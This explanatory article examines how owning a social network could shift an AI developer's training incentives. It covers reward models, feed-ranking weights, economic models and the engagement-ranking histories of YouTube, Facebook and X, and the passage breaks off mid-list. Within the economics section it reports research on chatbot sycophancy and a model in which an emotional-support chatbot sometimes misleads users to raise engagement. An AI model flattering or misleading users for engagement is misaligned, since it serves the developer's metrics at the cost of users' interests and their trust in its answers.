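# How owning a social network changes an AI developer's training incentives

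## Which AI developers own social networks, and what is a training incentive?

Several companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also own a social network. A social network is a service where users post the content and software mostly chooses what each person sees. xAI develops the chatbot Grok and owns X, formerly Twitter. Meta, Google, ByteDance and Tencent also develop frontier models and own social networks. These companies are integrated developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone developers because they train frontier models but own no large social network.

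A training incentive is anything a developer stands to gain or lose by training its model to behave one way rather than another. Suppose a chatbot can either answer a question in two sentences or add an invitation to keep talking. A company that sells subscriptions at a flat price pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it may prefer the short answer, though it also wants the customer to renew. A company that sells advertising beside the conversation earns more if the user keeps talking. Either company may choose not to act on its incentive, so evidence about what a developer stands to gain is weaker than evidence about what it did.

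Owning a network might add incentives of this kind or remove some. Understanding how requires some knowledge of how developers train a model and how a network fills a feed, which are more similar than they may seem.

### How developers build a language model

Training starts with a large amount of text from web pages, books, computer code and sometimes social network posts. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts the model to make the piece that actually came next more probable. For example, the model should assign a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". These adjustments change the model's weights. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale of xAI's parent company, defines weights as "internal numerical values" that training adjusts so that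 the model can recognise patterns in data.

At this stage a model continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because many web pages look like that. Post-training turns it into something that answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers. A tester asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant; answer A sets out the risks and answer B is all enthusiasm. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person picks A over B:

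P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula gives 0.73 for scores of 2 and 1, which predicts that about 73 people in 100 would pick A. Training sets the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward signal. The software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because training can otherwise produce strange text that scores well but that nobody likes.

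The procedure does not specify whose choices count. Careful paid testers may prefer answer A, while likes from people reading a public reply may favour B. Training on those likes would then push the weights towards enthusiasm. The source of the judgements hardly matters when a program can check the answer, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. A social network therefore has most room to influence rewards where quality is a matter of opinion, as in personal advice or politics.

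### How a network fills a feed

A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to each available item and orders the feed by those predictions. It works from engagement metrics, which are counts of users' clicks, replies, reactions and time spent. A post with forty replies has the same reply count whether people wrote thanks or insults.

A feed might rank posts by their expected points, with one point for a like and ten for a reply. If the system predicts a 20% chance that a user will like a friend's holiday photograph and a 1% chance that they will reply, the photograph scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. If it predicts 5% and 6% for a post mocking the user's football club, that post scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and ranks first. If staff then cut a reply to one point, the photograph ranks first, by 0.21 to 0.11, even though the predictions haven't changed.

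A recommender and a reward model both predict how people will react, and the software then favours whatever scores highest. A recommender chooses among existing posts, while post-training changes what a language model writes. A company that owns both a social network and a language model has years of records of how people reacted to text, and could train the model on those records.

### Who owns what in December 2026

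| Company | Chatbot | Social network | How the company came to have both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok | X | xAI bought X in March 2025 |
| Meta | Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram | Began as a network, then built AI models |
| Google | Gemini | YouTube | Bought YouTube in 2006 |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Douyin in China; TikTok abroad, with only a minority stake in the US | Began with recommendation apps, then built AI models |
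| Tencent | Yuanbao | Weixin (WeChat abroad), which includes a video feed | Began with messaging, then built AI models |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | None | |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | |

Microsoft is a borderline case. It owns LinkedIn and trains some models of its own, but its Copilot products have relied heavily on OpenAI's.

xAI is the one company in the table that started as an AI laboratory and acquired a network afterwards. Its purchase of X took effect on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded and runs, bought xAI in turn on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares that June. The AI business has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence",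 according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Most of the record of its conduct dates from its years as xAI, and that remains the clearest name for it. Its Grok 4.7 model came out in September 2026, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported.

Comparing Grok before and after the March 2025 merger of X and xAI is a poor way to measure the effects of joint ownership. Musk already ran both companies when xAI launched the first Grok in November 2023, sixteen months before the merger, so much of what joint ownership could do may have begun well before then. SpaceX combined the companies' past accounts in its prospectus because the deals were between businesses "under common control".

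X is much smaller than Facebook or YouTube, which have billions of users. SpaceX's figure for the end of March 2026 is about 550 million monthly users for X and Grok together, adjusted to avoid counting people twice, so it is an upper limit for X. This is the number usually given for X's audience, and Social Media Today, a trade publication, mistakenly reports it as the figure for X alone. About 117 million of the combined users, or 21%, used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier.

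SpaceX also reports roughly 350 million posts a day, a figure that needs care for similar reasons. It counts replies, reposts and quotes as well as original posts, includes some of Grok's own activity, and may include posts written by AI. X reported 500 million posts a day in 2023, but according to Social Media Today, only 100 million of those were original posts and another 100 million were replies. The rest were quotes and reposts. The amount of new human writing each day is probably much smaller than the 350 million figure suggests.

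In January 2026, under threat of a ban, ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture and kept a 19.9% stake. The business has 200 million users, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026). The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together hold 45%, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third. The venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm, retrains it on American data, and controls content moderation in the United States. ByteDance no longer controls the American business, but Fortune (2026) reported that it will still earn meaningful revenue from it. In China, ByteDance owns Douyin outright.

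OpenAI tried to start a social network in September 2025, when it released an app for its Sora video model that let people put themselves into short AI-made videos and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January downloads had fallen 45%, and in March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app to save staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI is a standalone developer because this attempt failed, so it may still have an interest in feeds.

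OpenAI has no social network, but it does have a large audience. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, more than ten times the number who use Grok's features in a month. Anthropic has no network either, but Social Media Today reports that it has agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use the data centres of xAI, which does have one.

### Four routes from ownership to training

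Owning a social network could affect how a developer trains its model through the reward signal, the data, the money, or the owner's control over staff and priorities. Each of these is a hypothesis to test against the rival explanation that a developer without a network would have done the same.

xAI could train a reward model on public reactions to Grok's replies on X, where people like them, repost them and argue with them. It has a commercial reason to care about these reactions, since SpaceX told investors that it means to raise X's revenue by "increasing engagement across our users". But that plan doesn't show how Grok is trained, and OpenAI could draw rewards from more than a billion people's conversations without owning a social network. Evidence for an effect of ownership would have to involve something that the network adds. One possibility is the approval that a reply on X earns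 from onlookers, since a private chat yields only the reaction of the person who asked.

Posts can also serve as training text. SpaceX describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. A model learns tone as well as facts from its training text, so training on many posts might make it better informed about current slang and events, or cruder, or both. The size of the effect depends on what share of the text comes from the network and how the developer filters it. If rivals can buy or collect equivalent data, the posts give the network's owner no special incentive.

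A profitable social network can cross-subsidize an AI laboratory, and a laboratory whose parent company is willing to wait for returns can delay a release or test for longer. But the laboratory may also come under pressure to build whatever keeps people scrolling. xAI fits neither case neatly, because SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, lost money in 2025, while SpaceX's satellite internet business made a profit.

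Someone who controls both an AI developer and a social network can move engineers from safety testing to the feed, or bring a launch forward to suit the network. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the shareholder votes after its listing, enough to choose the whole board. That power comes from a class of shares with ten votes each, not from owning X, so the founder of a standalone developer with the same share structure would have just as much freedom. A decision by Musk about Grok is therefore evidence of an effect of owning X only if X's interests help to explain it.

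### Weights, instructions and product settings

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without further training. Developers usually place hidden written instructions before the user's first message, such as to keep answers short or treat news reports with suspicion. An employee can rewrite these instructions in minutes. The company can also change product settings, such as who may generate images, which filters check a reply before it appears, or whether the chatbot searches recent posts before answering. None of these changes affects the model's weights. Changing the weights takes further training, and the effects are then present wherever the model is used, including by business customers who access it through a programming interface and write their own instructions.

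News reports often don't distinguish between these changes. If a chatbot on a social network starts to answer political questions more combatively, the cause could be a new line of instructions, a setting that feeds it the day's angriest posts, or new weights. Outsiders can narrow the possibilities by sending the same questions through the programming interface, with search off and neutral instructions. If the tone persists, the weights become the more likely cause, although a developer can also add hidden instructions to requests sent this way.

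SpaceX tells investors that "direct, real-time access" to X makes Grok's answers fresher and better grounded. A chatbot can get that benefit by reading posts when it answers, without any change to its weights, so one could infer little about training from even a large gain in freshness.

Instructions can still affect a model's weights later. Grok's replies on X become posts. If xAI trains its next model on posts made while a temporary instruction was in place, the training data will include answers that came from that instruction, unless the company filters them out. Showing that this had happened would require evidence about the training data, which a screenshot of an odd reply does not provide.

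## What does economic theory predict when one company owns both?

When a developer retrains its chatbot, it can change how strongly the chatbot encourages people to keep talking. Let a measure this on a scale from 0, where the chatbot answers the question and stops, to 1, where it flatters the user and ends every answer with a reason to stay. A small model with invented numbers shows how owning a social network could lead the developer to raise or lower a.

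### A model of one choice

Suppose that a standalone developer's monthly profit, in millions of dollars, is

100 + 20a − 20a²

The 20a is extra income from users who come back more often. The 20a² is the cost of annoyed customers cancelling and of computing spent on messages nobody needed. Because a is squared, this cost starts small and rises faster as a grows. At a = 0.1 the developer gains 2 and loses 0.2, while at a = 1 it gains 20 and loses 20.

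The developer should keep raising a as long as extra eagerness adds more income than cost. Income rises at a constant rate of 20, while cost rises at a rate of 40a, the derivative of 20a². These rates are equal when 40a = 20, so profit is highest at a = 0.5, where it is 100 + 10 − 5 = 105.

Now suppose the developer owns a social network, and an eager chatbot keeps people there longer, so they see more advertisements. If this adds 10a to profit, total profit becomes 100 + 30a − 20a², leaving out the network's other profits, which don't vary with a and so don't affect the choice. Profit is highest when 40a = 30, so the developer chooses a = 0.75.

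An eager chatbot may also damage the network by filling the feed with replies, which drives away some readers and advertisers. If these losses come to 15a, the total is 100 + 15a − 20a². This is highest where 40a = 15, at a = 0.375, which is lower than the standalone developer's choice.

Write m for the rate at which eagerness adds advertising income and h for the rate at which it harms the network. The best choice is

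a = 0.5 + (m − h)/40

Ownership makes the chatbot more eager if m is larger than h, and less eager if h is larger. Both are marginal rates, and comparing totals instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose the damage is 15a² instead of 15a, because readers tolerate a few chatbot replies but not many. At a = 0.5, the owner gains 5 in extra advertising and loses 3.75 from the damage. But further eagerness would add advertising income at a rate of 10 and damage at a rate of 15, so the owner does better by cutting a to about 0.43.

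With the advertising income and no damage, the owner earns 110 at a = 0.5 and 111.25 at a = 0.75, so leaving the chatbot alone would reduce its profit by only about 1%. Profit is nearly flat around its peak in any model of this shape, so the preferences of whoever runs the company can outweigh a modest incentive. The model also counts only profit. If the chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision and she remains a happy customer, the developer loses nothing, so even 0.375 could be far too high for users.

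### How eager would a standalone developer's chatbot be?

The starting point of 0.5 matters as much as the terms added to it, and it depends on the 20a² term, which assumes that users eventually tire of an eager chatbot. The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed 30 decision tasks with a chatbot. The ordinary version tended to agree with them and flatter them in all 30. People found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and demand for it was lower. However, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy raised users' trust and reliance, and concludes that developers have few incentives to curb it. The two results are compatible if people enjoy the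 usual amount of flattery but dislike more, as 20a − 20a² describes.

A developer could end up with a sycophantic chatbot without seeking engagement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who check surprising answers more closely than answers that confirm what they already thought. In the model, that difference is enough to produce sycophancy, even though nothing rewards agreement. So a flattering chatbot on a company's own network is weak evidence that the network caused the flattery.

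A developer can also sell advertising without owning a network. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) says chatbot providers are unlikely to profit from subscriptions alone, and warns that personalised advertising would give them the same incentive to maximise engagement that social media companies have. A standalone developer that earned 10a from advertisements inside its chatbot would choose 0.75, as the network's owner did. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models such advertisements without a social network, and concludes that the provider should show one only when the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of an answer without it, in users who stay and eventually subscribe. Owning a network adds the income from advertisements on the feed and any harm the chatbot does there.

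Ownership also changes nothing if the developer already pursues engagement as far as it can. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that benefits only from user engagement. Suppose there is a 30% chance that talking to the chatbot would help a user. She gains 0.4 if she talks when it would help, 0.6 if she stays away when it would not, and nothing otherwise. Without advice she stays away, because her average payoff is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 if she talks. The chatbot gets the most engagement by recommending a talk whenever it would help and in two sevenths of the cases when it would not. The recommendation is then just reliable enough for her to follow. She talks half the time, and her average payoff is still 0.42.

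In this model, the chatbot gains by occasionally misleading users, who are no worse off on average, but only because they know how often it misleads them. A lonely user who overestimated its honesty would be worse off. A company that earned twice as much from each conversation would choose exactly the same lies, so owning a social network can change the choice only if the developer is trading engagement off against something else.

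### Who pays for a free feed?

The advertising term exists because most users of a social network pay nothing. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, analysed businesses that must attract two groups at once, such as cardholders and shops, or readers and advertisers. Each group comes only if the other does, so the company must decide how to attract both while making money overall. Schmalensee (2014), in *An Instant Classic*, ranks this work among the most important contributions of Tirole, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year.

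Suppose a network has 100 users who each see 200 advertisements a month, and advertisers pay one cent per view. The network earns $2 per user, or $200 a month. If it charges users $1 a month and 60 of them leave, it earns $3 from each of the remaining 40, or $120. It therefore earns more by letting everyone in free and selling their attention to advertisers. A chatbot can help attract that attention by giving people another reason to visit.

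In the same example, if advertisers leave and the price of a view falls from 1 cent to 0.6 cents because fewer are bidding, the network's income falls from $200 to $120. To make up the loss through views alone, it would need each user to see about 333 advertisements instead of 200. A network that has lost advertisers might therefore try to win them back by removing content they object to, or try to get users to spend more time on the network.

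X earns money from both subscriptions and advertising. It had about 4.4 million Premium and Premium+ subscribers, according to Social Media Today, which is fewer than 1% of its users. But in 2025 revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million, while advertising revenue rose by $116 million, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of its prospectus. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, answers without advertisements become more attractive as subscriptions become more valuable. If subscription revenue kept growing faster than advertising revenue at X, owning the network would add less to the incentive for eagerness than X's reliance on advertising might suggest.

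### Harms that an owner bears

The best economic argument for joint ownership is that it gives the developer a reason to train its chatbot not to drive readers away from the network. If a standalone developer's chatbot writes a million tiresome comments on someone else's network and readers leave, the developer loses nothing. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A developer that owns the network bears at least part of this cost itself.

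A social network can lose a lot of revenue when advertisers leave. X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, which SpaceX attributes to the loss of advertising partners. That drop equals a fifth of the $2,961 million in revenue that the whole AI segment, which includes X, earned in 2023. The filing doesn't blame Grok for the departures, so the figure is little evidence of how a chatbot affects advertisers. SpaceX does warn investors that harmful output from Grok could damage its brand and reputation. Standalone developers also risk damage to their brands, but they don't risk losing advertisers on a social network.

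How much this restrains the owner depends on how much of the harm falls on its own network. Suppose a chatbot's output does 15a of damage across all social networks and its owner's network suffers 40% of it. The owner weighs a loss of 6a against 10a of advertising income and chooses a = 0.6, a more eager setting than the standalone developer's 0.5. It chooses less than 0.5 only if its own network suffers more than two thirds of the damage. The owner of a small network whose users' screenshots are shared widely elsewhere would bear less of the harm than the owner of a dominant one. Some harms don't reduce any company's profits. *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) finds that without adequate regulation the amount of truthful information may fall and the share of misinformation may rise, which hurts even people who use no social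 network.

Other companies' models can also pollute the feed. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform where every creator has access to the same generative AI. In equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand, and the mix of content departs from the reference mix unless the AI reproduces that mix perfectly. In the model, no scheme for paying creators prevents this. If people on X can paste in text from ChatGPT, training Grok to hold back will not keep the feed clean. xAI should therefore count only the damage Grok adds beyond what would occur without it.

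### Rewards for what a company can measure

An owner that would lose money from a polluted feed still has to get its staff to take that loss into account. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could reward results. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

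The result applies when two tasks compete for the same effort and the employer cannot measure one of them. The employer can then protect the unmeasured task only by weakening the reward for the measured one.

Minutes of use are easy to measure, but safety is harder because bad advice may do its damage months later and out of sight. Suppose a chatbot team on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week and divides them as its manager asks. If the value of its work is engagement hours multiplied by safety hours, an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. Then the manager offers a bonus for minutes of use. An hour on safety now earns the team less than an hour on engagement, so it works 45 hours on engagement and none on safety, and the value falls to 45 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus for the measured task is zero when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and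 the two kinds of effort are interchangeable to the worker.

If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, a smaller bonus may be right. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, their formula comes to

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and k is how many unmeasured hours each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose engagement is measured and safety is not. If an hour on engagement is worth $100, an hour on safety is worth $80, and k is 0.5, the best reward is $60 per hour of engagement work. If an hour on safety is worth $200 instead, the best reward is zero. But k can be negative. Engineers who study why people abandon conversations might also come across dangerous answers, and rewarding their engagement work would then increase safety work too. If k is −0.5 and an hour on safety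 is again worth $80, the best reward is $140.

The theory therefore predicts that rewards for engagement harm safety only under a certain condition, which the developer partly controls. If the developer has good tests for dangerous answers, it can also reward good results on those tests, so the problem remains only for dangers that the tests miss.

Standalone developers also count minutes and have the same problem. A network adds more counts, such as likes and replies, and raises the value of the time they represent. If feed advertising raises B₁ from $100 to $150, the profit-maximizing reward rises from $60 to $110, and more hours move away from safety.

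The same paper also contains an opposing argument, about a worker using a machine whose wear can't be measured. A worker paid by output will overwork the employer's machine, so the employer does better to pay a fixed wage. But a worker who owns the machine will look after it, so the employer can safely pay a high rate for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit rewards for sales or profit.

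A standalone developer that is paid per minute to run its chatbot on someone else's social network has a reason to increase minutes of use even if this erodes the goodwill of readers and advertisers, much as a worker on piece rates has a reason to overuse a borrowed machine. A developer that owns the network bears that loss itself, so it has a reason to reward its chatbot team less for minutes of use. It may not do so, however, because owning the network does not determine its bonus and promotion rules.

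### What does ownership add to a contract?

In the worked model, a separate developer would choose 0.375, just as an owner would, if its contract with the network paid it 10a for the extra advertising and charged it 15a for the damage. In practice, the network can count minutes but would struggle to prove how many readers left because of the chatbot. If the contract covers only the advertising income, the developer chooses 0.75. On these numbers, ownership produces the more restrained chatbot because an owner takes into account damage that is too hard to write into a contract.

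xAI and X did a good deal without a merger. Grok had learned from posts on X since 2023, and X had already carried Grok to its users. X also licenses data to other companies, and SpaceX reports that this revenue grew by $90 million in 2024 and $88 million in 2025. The 2025 merger was an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk said it would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent", as Fortune (2025) reported. Contracts can cover most of that list.

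Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. They define ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then wants a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. In their account, a merger changes who makes these decisions. It does not by itself reveal anything that an audit of a separate company could not, or make any contract clause cheaper to write.

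A 2023 contract might let an AI developer train on a social network's posts without mentioning the use of likes as a reward signal, or experiments that show two versions of a reply to different users and compare their reactions. If a separate developer later wanted to do either, it would need the network's permission, and the network could refuse or charge for it. A company that owns both the developer and the network doesn't need permission. It can also refuse rivals, and *Foreclosure Incentives with Network Effects* (Johnen and Shekhar, 2026) finds that the incentive to do so is stronger when a rival's growth makes the owner's own product less valuable.

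A developer decides what to build with that bargain in mind. Suppose software for turning X's reactions into rewards costs 6 to build, adds 10 in value, and is useless anywhere else. A separate developer expects to give up half of the 10 when it negotiates for access, so it would spend 6 to get 5 and doesn't build. An owner keeps the whole 10, so it builds. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides always reach an efficient bargain once the facts are known, so in their model ownership distorts the earlier investments, while later decisions are efficient given those investments. Applied to AI, this gives the fairly narrow prediction that an integrated developer will invest more in training tools that work only with its own network.

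Control also has a drawback, because an owner cannot credibly promise to interfere only when interference helps. Its rights cover exactly the decisions that nobody could list in advance. X's managers might work less on the quality of the feed if they expect xAI to fill it with Grok's replies. Grossman and Hart argue that one firm should buy another only when control increases the productivity of its own management by more than the loss of control reduces the other's.

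Because Musk already controlled both xAI and X, their merger changed how the profits were shared more than who made the decisions. For example, a controller who owns 60% of a developer and 30% of a network gets half as much from a dollar of the network's profit as from a dollar of the developer's. He therefore counts only half of the 10a in advertising income and chooses a = 0.625. After a merger, he owns the same share of both businesses and chooses a = 0.75. If his two stakes had been equal from the start, the merger would not have changed his choice. When the companies are separate, investors in one can also object if its managers sacrifice it for the other. A merger removes that restraint, which this calculation omits.

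### Models of platforms with their own AI

Economists have begun to model platforms that run generative AI alongside human creators, though mostly for businesses other than social networks. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells creators' work at a set price and keeps a fixed share of each sale. The platform decides whether to add its own AI, trained on that work, and whether to pay creators for the training data. If creators receive 70% of a $10 sale, the platform keeps $3, but it keeps the full $10 if the customer buys the AI's work instead and the platform doesn't pay for training data. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) model creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and whether to share their work with the platform's AI. The paper's aim is to find payments that lead all of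 them to share.

Two of these assumptions fail for a frontier model on a social network. In the first model, the platform's AI earns nothing unless it trains on the creators' work, but a frontier model learns from the whole web and would still sell without the network's posts. Readers of a feed also don't buy individual posts, so there is no price to set. *AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) models platforms that seek engagement, and finds that voters and parties become more polarised as a result. The AI in that paper recommends content to people but doesn't talk to them, so the result applies to an integrated developer's feed, and to its chatbot only if the chatbot helps to rank the posts.

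None of these models includes a developer that chooses how to train a chatbot while earning advertising income from a feed, as the worked example at the start of this section does. One mechanism from the marketplace models still applies. X shares revenue with some people who post there, and SpaceX reports that its revenue-sharing and creator fees rose by $45 million in 2025. If a minute spent on a creator's posts brings in one cent of advertising and the creator gets half, the network keeps half a cent. A minute spent reading Grok's replies on the same feed brings in the same cent, and there is no creator to pay, though xAI has to pay for the computing. As computing gets cheaper, m rises, and the owner has more reason to train the chatbot to hold people's attention.

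## What happened when social networks trained their recommenders on engagement?

Social networks were training software to hold people's attention long before chatbots became popular, and they measured much of the effect. This record shows what happens to a product when a company optimizes it for clicks, comments or minutes, and what the company loses by stopping. Most of the record predates frontier language models, so it provides little evidence about what owning both a social network and an AI developer adds.

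### How software scores a feed

When someone opens X, the software gathers a few thousand posts, scores them, keeps the best 50 and shows about 35, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's code. As in the earlier example of the holiday photograph, the software multiplies the probability that this viewer will take each action by a weight, and adds up the results:

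score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but staff choose the weights. In August 2026 X's weights included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post.

Suppose the candidates include a guide to repairing a bicycle and an insult aimed at cyclists. For the guide, the model predicts a 10% chance that the viewer will like it, a 1% chance that she will reply and a 0.5% chance that she will copy the link. The guide scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20. For the insult, the model predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.04% chance of a report. The insult scores 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.094 = 0.226, so it ranks above the guide. If X went back to Twitter's 2023 weight of −369 for a report and changed nothing else, the insult would score 0.172 and rank below the guide.

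X's formula multiplies each action's weight by the predicted chance of that action, and doesn't count the likes and reports a post has already received. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of -234, so with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.004% chance of a report, the like adds 0.02 and the report subtracts about 0.009. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and Social Media Today also describes the weights as points for each action. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X added a note to its code to explain the formula. According to the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect.

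### YouTube moves from clicks to minutes to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Suppose 10% of people click on a shocking thumbnail and leave after half a minute, while 4% click on a cookery lesson and watch for eight minutes. Ranking by clicks favours the shocking video, even though the lesson has a higher expected viewing time per recommendation (0.32 minutes, compared with 0.05).

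In 2012, YouTube changed its recommendations to favor watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, said in the 2021 company post *On YouTube's Recommendation System* that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the drop because it thought watch time was a better sign of value than clicks. It also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

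People can also spend an hour on videos and regret it, so YouTube began to ask viewers to rate what they had watched from one to five stars. It counted time as "valued" only if the viewer gave four or five. Few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. It then used these predicted ratings to rank videos, along with predicted clicks and watch time.

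Goodrow also reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. He was defending his employer and the gain is small, but it suggests that in this case YouTube could show less of this material without losing watch time.

Neither watch time nor satisfaction surveys measure whether a video is true. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat may give five stars to a flat-Earth video. In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or that misinformed people in harmful ways. It therefore had human evaluators judge such videos and trained software on their judgements.

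### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook also shifted its focus from time spent to conversation. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Soon afterwards he said that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

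The company turned the new aim into a point system. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, from leaked documents, that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how close the two people were. Before multipliers, ten significant comments in a furious argument were worth as much as 300 likes.

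Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage to keep their audiences. One Polish party estimated that the change to the formula had pushed the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. The company replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook. That is a fair objection to blaming the formula for polarisation in general, but it doesn't explain why a party would say it had changed its posts to suit the formula.

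Changing one weight in a recommender can change what users see, as Facebook's angry-face reaction shows. In 2017 Facebook made every emoji reaction, including the angry one, worth five likes, as Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021. It cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight to one and a half likes in 2020, and later to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before.

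Facebook may have given up little by making this change, because angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. Facebook's staff also proposed that the company stop boosting posts that its software predicted long chains of people would reshare. The company did this for political and health posts in 2020. According to an internal memo seen by the Journal, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. By then the company was using that measure both to rank posts and to decide whether a fix to the ranking was worth making.

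### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter published parts of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He found that the system predicted engagement much as other large networks' systems did. But Twitter was the first major network to publish the formula it used to weigh different kinds of engagement.

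The recommender's weights gave replies far more influence than likes. PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, or 150 times that of a like. This favored posts that start exchanges, whether friendly or hostile.

Narayanan approved of two features of Twitter's formula. It gave negative feedback a large weight, so people could improve their feeds by indicating what they disliked. It also appeared to ignore whether someone would pause over a post while scrolling. He argued that rewarding such pauses amplifies "trashy content" that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it. However, Twitter did reward a similar behavior, giving a weight of 10 to opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes.

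Twitter's ranking code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, two years before the company merged with xAI. The ranking therefore served the company's subscription business as well as its users' predicted interests. The boosted posts did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people, because reach also depends on which other posts compete for the same places.

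### X's ranking system in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new ranking code within a week and update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released the code on 20 January and made a substantial update on 15 May. It did not publish the weights until 13 August, when it also added its filters and the code that trains the ranking model. The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch.

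The ranking model, called Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released for anyone to use. Phoenix uses a record of what a person liked, replied to and shared to predict what that person will do with a new post, whereas Grok-1 predicts the next word in a text. The score Phoenix gives a post doesn't depend on which other posts are candidates.

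Older recommenders relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as a score for the author's reputation. X (2026) reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving Phoenix to learn what matters from people's behaviour. Staff still shape the final order, however. JOPR lists several adjustments that the software makes after adding up the score:

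- It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75.
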